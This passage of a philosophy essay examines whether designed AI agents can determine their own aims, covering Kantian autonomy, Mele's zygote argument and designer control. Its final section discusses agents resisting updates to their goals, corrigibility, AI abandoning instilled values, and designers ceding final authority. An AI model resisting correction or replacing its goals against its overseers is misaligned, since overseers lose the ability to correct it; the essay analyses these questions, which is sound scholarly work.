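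*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that an agent's actions have to be authentic, meaning that they depend on what that particular system has experienced and learned. It contrasts this with being merely self-driven, like an automated laboratory that plans its own experiments, and with governing oneself by self-made rules, as Kant's agent does. By the paper's criteria, the language models of 2024 weren't agents. Eko's later actions do depend on its own notes, so it has a better claim to be authentic than those models had.

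Some of the agents also made rules. One built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. But this rule was like the salesman's law against selling green cars, because the agent didn't need it and could drop it after a bad jump. Holding goals lightly is appropriate in games, and Cloos and colleagues count it as a sign of play, but a rule the agent can drop so easily isn't what Kant meant by a law.

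Eko also didn't choose the dispositions that made hopping round a monument seem worth doing. A file in its workspace described it as curious and easily bored. The researchers also ran five agents without that file and with a shorter prompt, but those agents still relied on a model that other people had trained. *MAGELLAN* specifies a criterion for its agent's goals. Nobody wrote one down for Eko, which makes the criterion harder to find but doesn't make it Eko's own.

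### Free will, ethics and risk

This might seem to ask too much. List has suggested testing whether an AI system has free will by asking whether our best explanation of its behaviour treats it as having intentions, alternatives and control over what it does. Frank Martela applied a similar test to Voyager in 2025 and concluded that it has "functional" free will. He argued that we can't make sense of what Voyager does in Minecraft without supposing that it has goals and chooses between ways of pursuing them. He reached the same conclusion about an imaginary assassin drone. Eko would presumably pass such a test too.

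This classification seems useful because it separates Voyager from a falling rock. But we can't learn much from it about whether an agent determines its own aims, since an agent such as the drone can pass while someone else dictates its goal. A chess program would also pass, even if its code left only one move really possible.

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim set a stricter standard for autonomy. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), they argue that a machine that met it would be ethical.

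1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons have to meet to be coherent.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

They defend step 3 with a version of Kant's test. A machine that lies because lying is convenient has to regard convenience as a sufficient reason for anyone to lie. But if everyone lied for that reason, nobody would believe the lies and the machine would gain nothing by lying, so its reason undermines itself. They grant that natural causes may also determine everything the machine does, because they think an action can be explained both by causes and by reasons.

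Step 2 is the weak point. When the clerk signs a false report to keep his job, his reason explains why he signed, even if he couldn't will that everyone do the same. Hooker and Kim could answer that such a reason only appears to explain the act. But then the clerk didn't act autonomously, and we have the same problem as Schmid, who couldn't say why anyone deserves blame for doing wrong. The conclusion would also be less reassuring than it seems, because we would still have to worry about robots that steal even if they didn't count as autonomous.

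The test also depends on describing the machine's reason correctly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance that uses its siren for patients who aren't emergencies. If its designer writes a separate rule for each route and hour, each rule passes, because other drivers would hardly notice if ambulances followed that one rule. But the general policy of using sirens to save time fails, because drivers would learn to ignore sirens. So someone has to identify the policy behind the rules, which may be very difficult in a large neural network.

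Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen are more worried. They point out that people sometimes make choices that change what they most deeply value, and argue that a machine with human-like intelligence would need the same ability. It might then abandon the values its makers gave it. They call this "existentialist risk", after the philosophers who emphasised such choices, and think it conflicts with any guarantee that a machine's values will stay aligned with ours.

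If Hooker and Kim are right, reason limits which goals such a machine could choose. But even a strict Kantian test would allow it to become a violinist or a nurse. The gardening robot could give up growing vegetables to make sculptures without doing anything wrong, except perhaps breaking an agreement, and its owner would still be left without vegetables. So Tubert and Tiehen's worry doesn't depend on the machine becoming evil.

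Ryan Tonkens raised a different problem in 2009, which White quotes at length in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers built an agent that was free and rational in Kant's sense, Kant's ethics would forbid them to treat it merely as a means. Tonkens argues that if they built it to serve their own purposes, they would violate the principle they wanted it to follow. They would also fail to get a machine that always does right, which is what they wanted, because a Kantian agent must be able to do wrong.

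White replies that we may even have a duty to create fully autonomous machines, and compares engineers to parents. The comparison does weaken Tonkens's argument. A couple can have a child partly to take over the family farm without wronging her, as long as they let her become a vet if she chooses. Kant's principle rules out treating someone *merely* as a means, and nobody can be treated that way before they exist. Engineers are more likely to wrong a Kantian machine after they create it, for example by resetting it whenever it takes up something they can't sell.

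### Being designed

Parents don't choose their child's values in advance, though, and perhaps that is why the child can determine herself and a machine can't. Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* (2006) tests this idea. In a world where earlier events determine everything, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg would grow into a person who would bring it about, and assembles that egg atom by atom. It becomes Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he considers his options carefully and does what Diana planned.

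1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely.
2. In a deterministic world, there is no relevant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how anyone else's did.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely.

Some compatibilists reject premise 1. They say that Ernie reasons and controls himself as well as his neighbour does, so if the neighbour is free, Ernie is too. Many people find this hard to accept when they think about Diana, but easier when they imagine spending an afternoon with Ernie.

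Others reject premise 2. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that Diana's intention controls what Ernie does in a way that nothing controls what his neighbour does. If she had foreseen different weather, she would have assembled a different egg, and the event she intended would still have happened. What the neighbour does also depends on earlier causes, but no one would have adjusted those causes to make sure he did it.

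Stephen Kearns thinks the argument fails on either reading. If Diana's planning is what makes Ernie unfree, his case is special and we can't draw conclusions from it about people whom nobody planned. If determinism alone makes him unfree, premise 1 assumes the conclusion and Diana's planning is irrelevant. An incompatibilist could answer that the story is still useful, since it may lead someone who had no opinion about determinism to notice that Ernie and his neighbour are alike. But she can't use it to persuade anyone who thinks both are free.

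Deery and Nahmias's reply is the most informative for designed agents because it makes the answer depend on the design. The designer of the realistic robot wanted it to grow tomatoes, and it will keep aiming at that whatever it learns. Its aim follows her intention as closely as Ernie's act follows Diana's. By contrast, the designer of a robot that can revise its evaluation can't say what it will value in ten years, and she hasn't arranged for it to value any particular thing. Similarly, some of the Eko agents found an effective technique that the makers of the island didn't know was possible.

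Her ignorance removes only one reason for attributing the robot's later values to her. It doesn't by itself make them the robot's own, since she would be just as ignorant if the robot picked them by counting radioactive clicks. The robot would also need to have revised its values by a kind of reasoning that could have shown it was wrong, as the music student could find out that the symphonies were dull.

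Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, accepts that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents but thinks most don't, and recommends letting artificial agents evolve instead. Evolution removes the plan for a particular agent, but an engineer who runs the simulation still decides which agents reproduce, so she could steer them towards tomatoes fairly reliably. If she doesn't make that choice, the agents will be about as free of a designer as people are. Strawson would say this makes no difference, because they still won't have chosen what they started with.

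### Control and authority

Designers make mistakes, so they have good reason to want the final say. If the tomato function turns out to reward the robot for stealing from the neighbors, the company will want to replace that function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist the change, for the same reason that it wouldn't switch functions itself.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals without this defect. It calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the agent were certain that updates sent through approved channels would never change its goal. A robot with such a goal has no reason to block or provoke an update. The five-layer agent achieves something similar by requiring the owner's approval for any change to its mission.

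A robot that resists updates to its goals is more independent than one that accepts them, but it is not more self-determining, because both got their aims from the designer. They differ in whether they follow her original wishes or her current ones. An agent with authority over its goals would sometimes refuse an update because it had found something wrong with the new goal, and sometimes accept one because it had found something wrong with its existing goal.

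The designer can't fully allow this and also keep final authority. She might let the robot object, and even promise to take its objections seriously, but as long as she can overrule it, she decides which of its reasons count. If she gives up that power, she has to trust its judgment before she has much evidence about it. Parents also give up control over their children gradually, but they have the experience of earlier generations to guide them, and a child's mistakes are usually small at first.

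A designer could instead restrict what the agent can do and let it choose its own goals. *Free agents* notes that an independent thinker might run inside a chatbot that can only answer yes or no. Cloos and colleagues let Eko take up anything it liked, but cut it off from the internet and from the simulator's code. Someone in prison can likewise decide what to care about. But this approach is much less practical in a garden, because the robot needs shears to do its job. If it decided to make sculptures instead of growing tomatoes, it could cut down most of the plants before anyone noticed.
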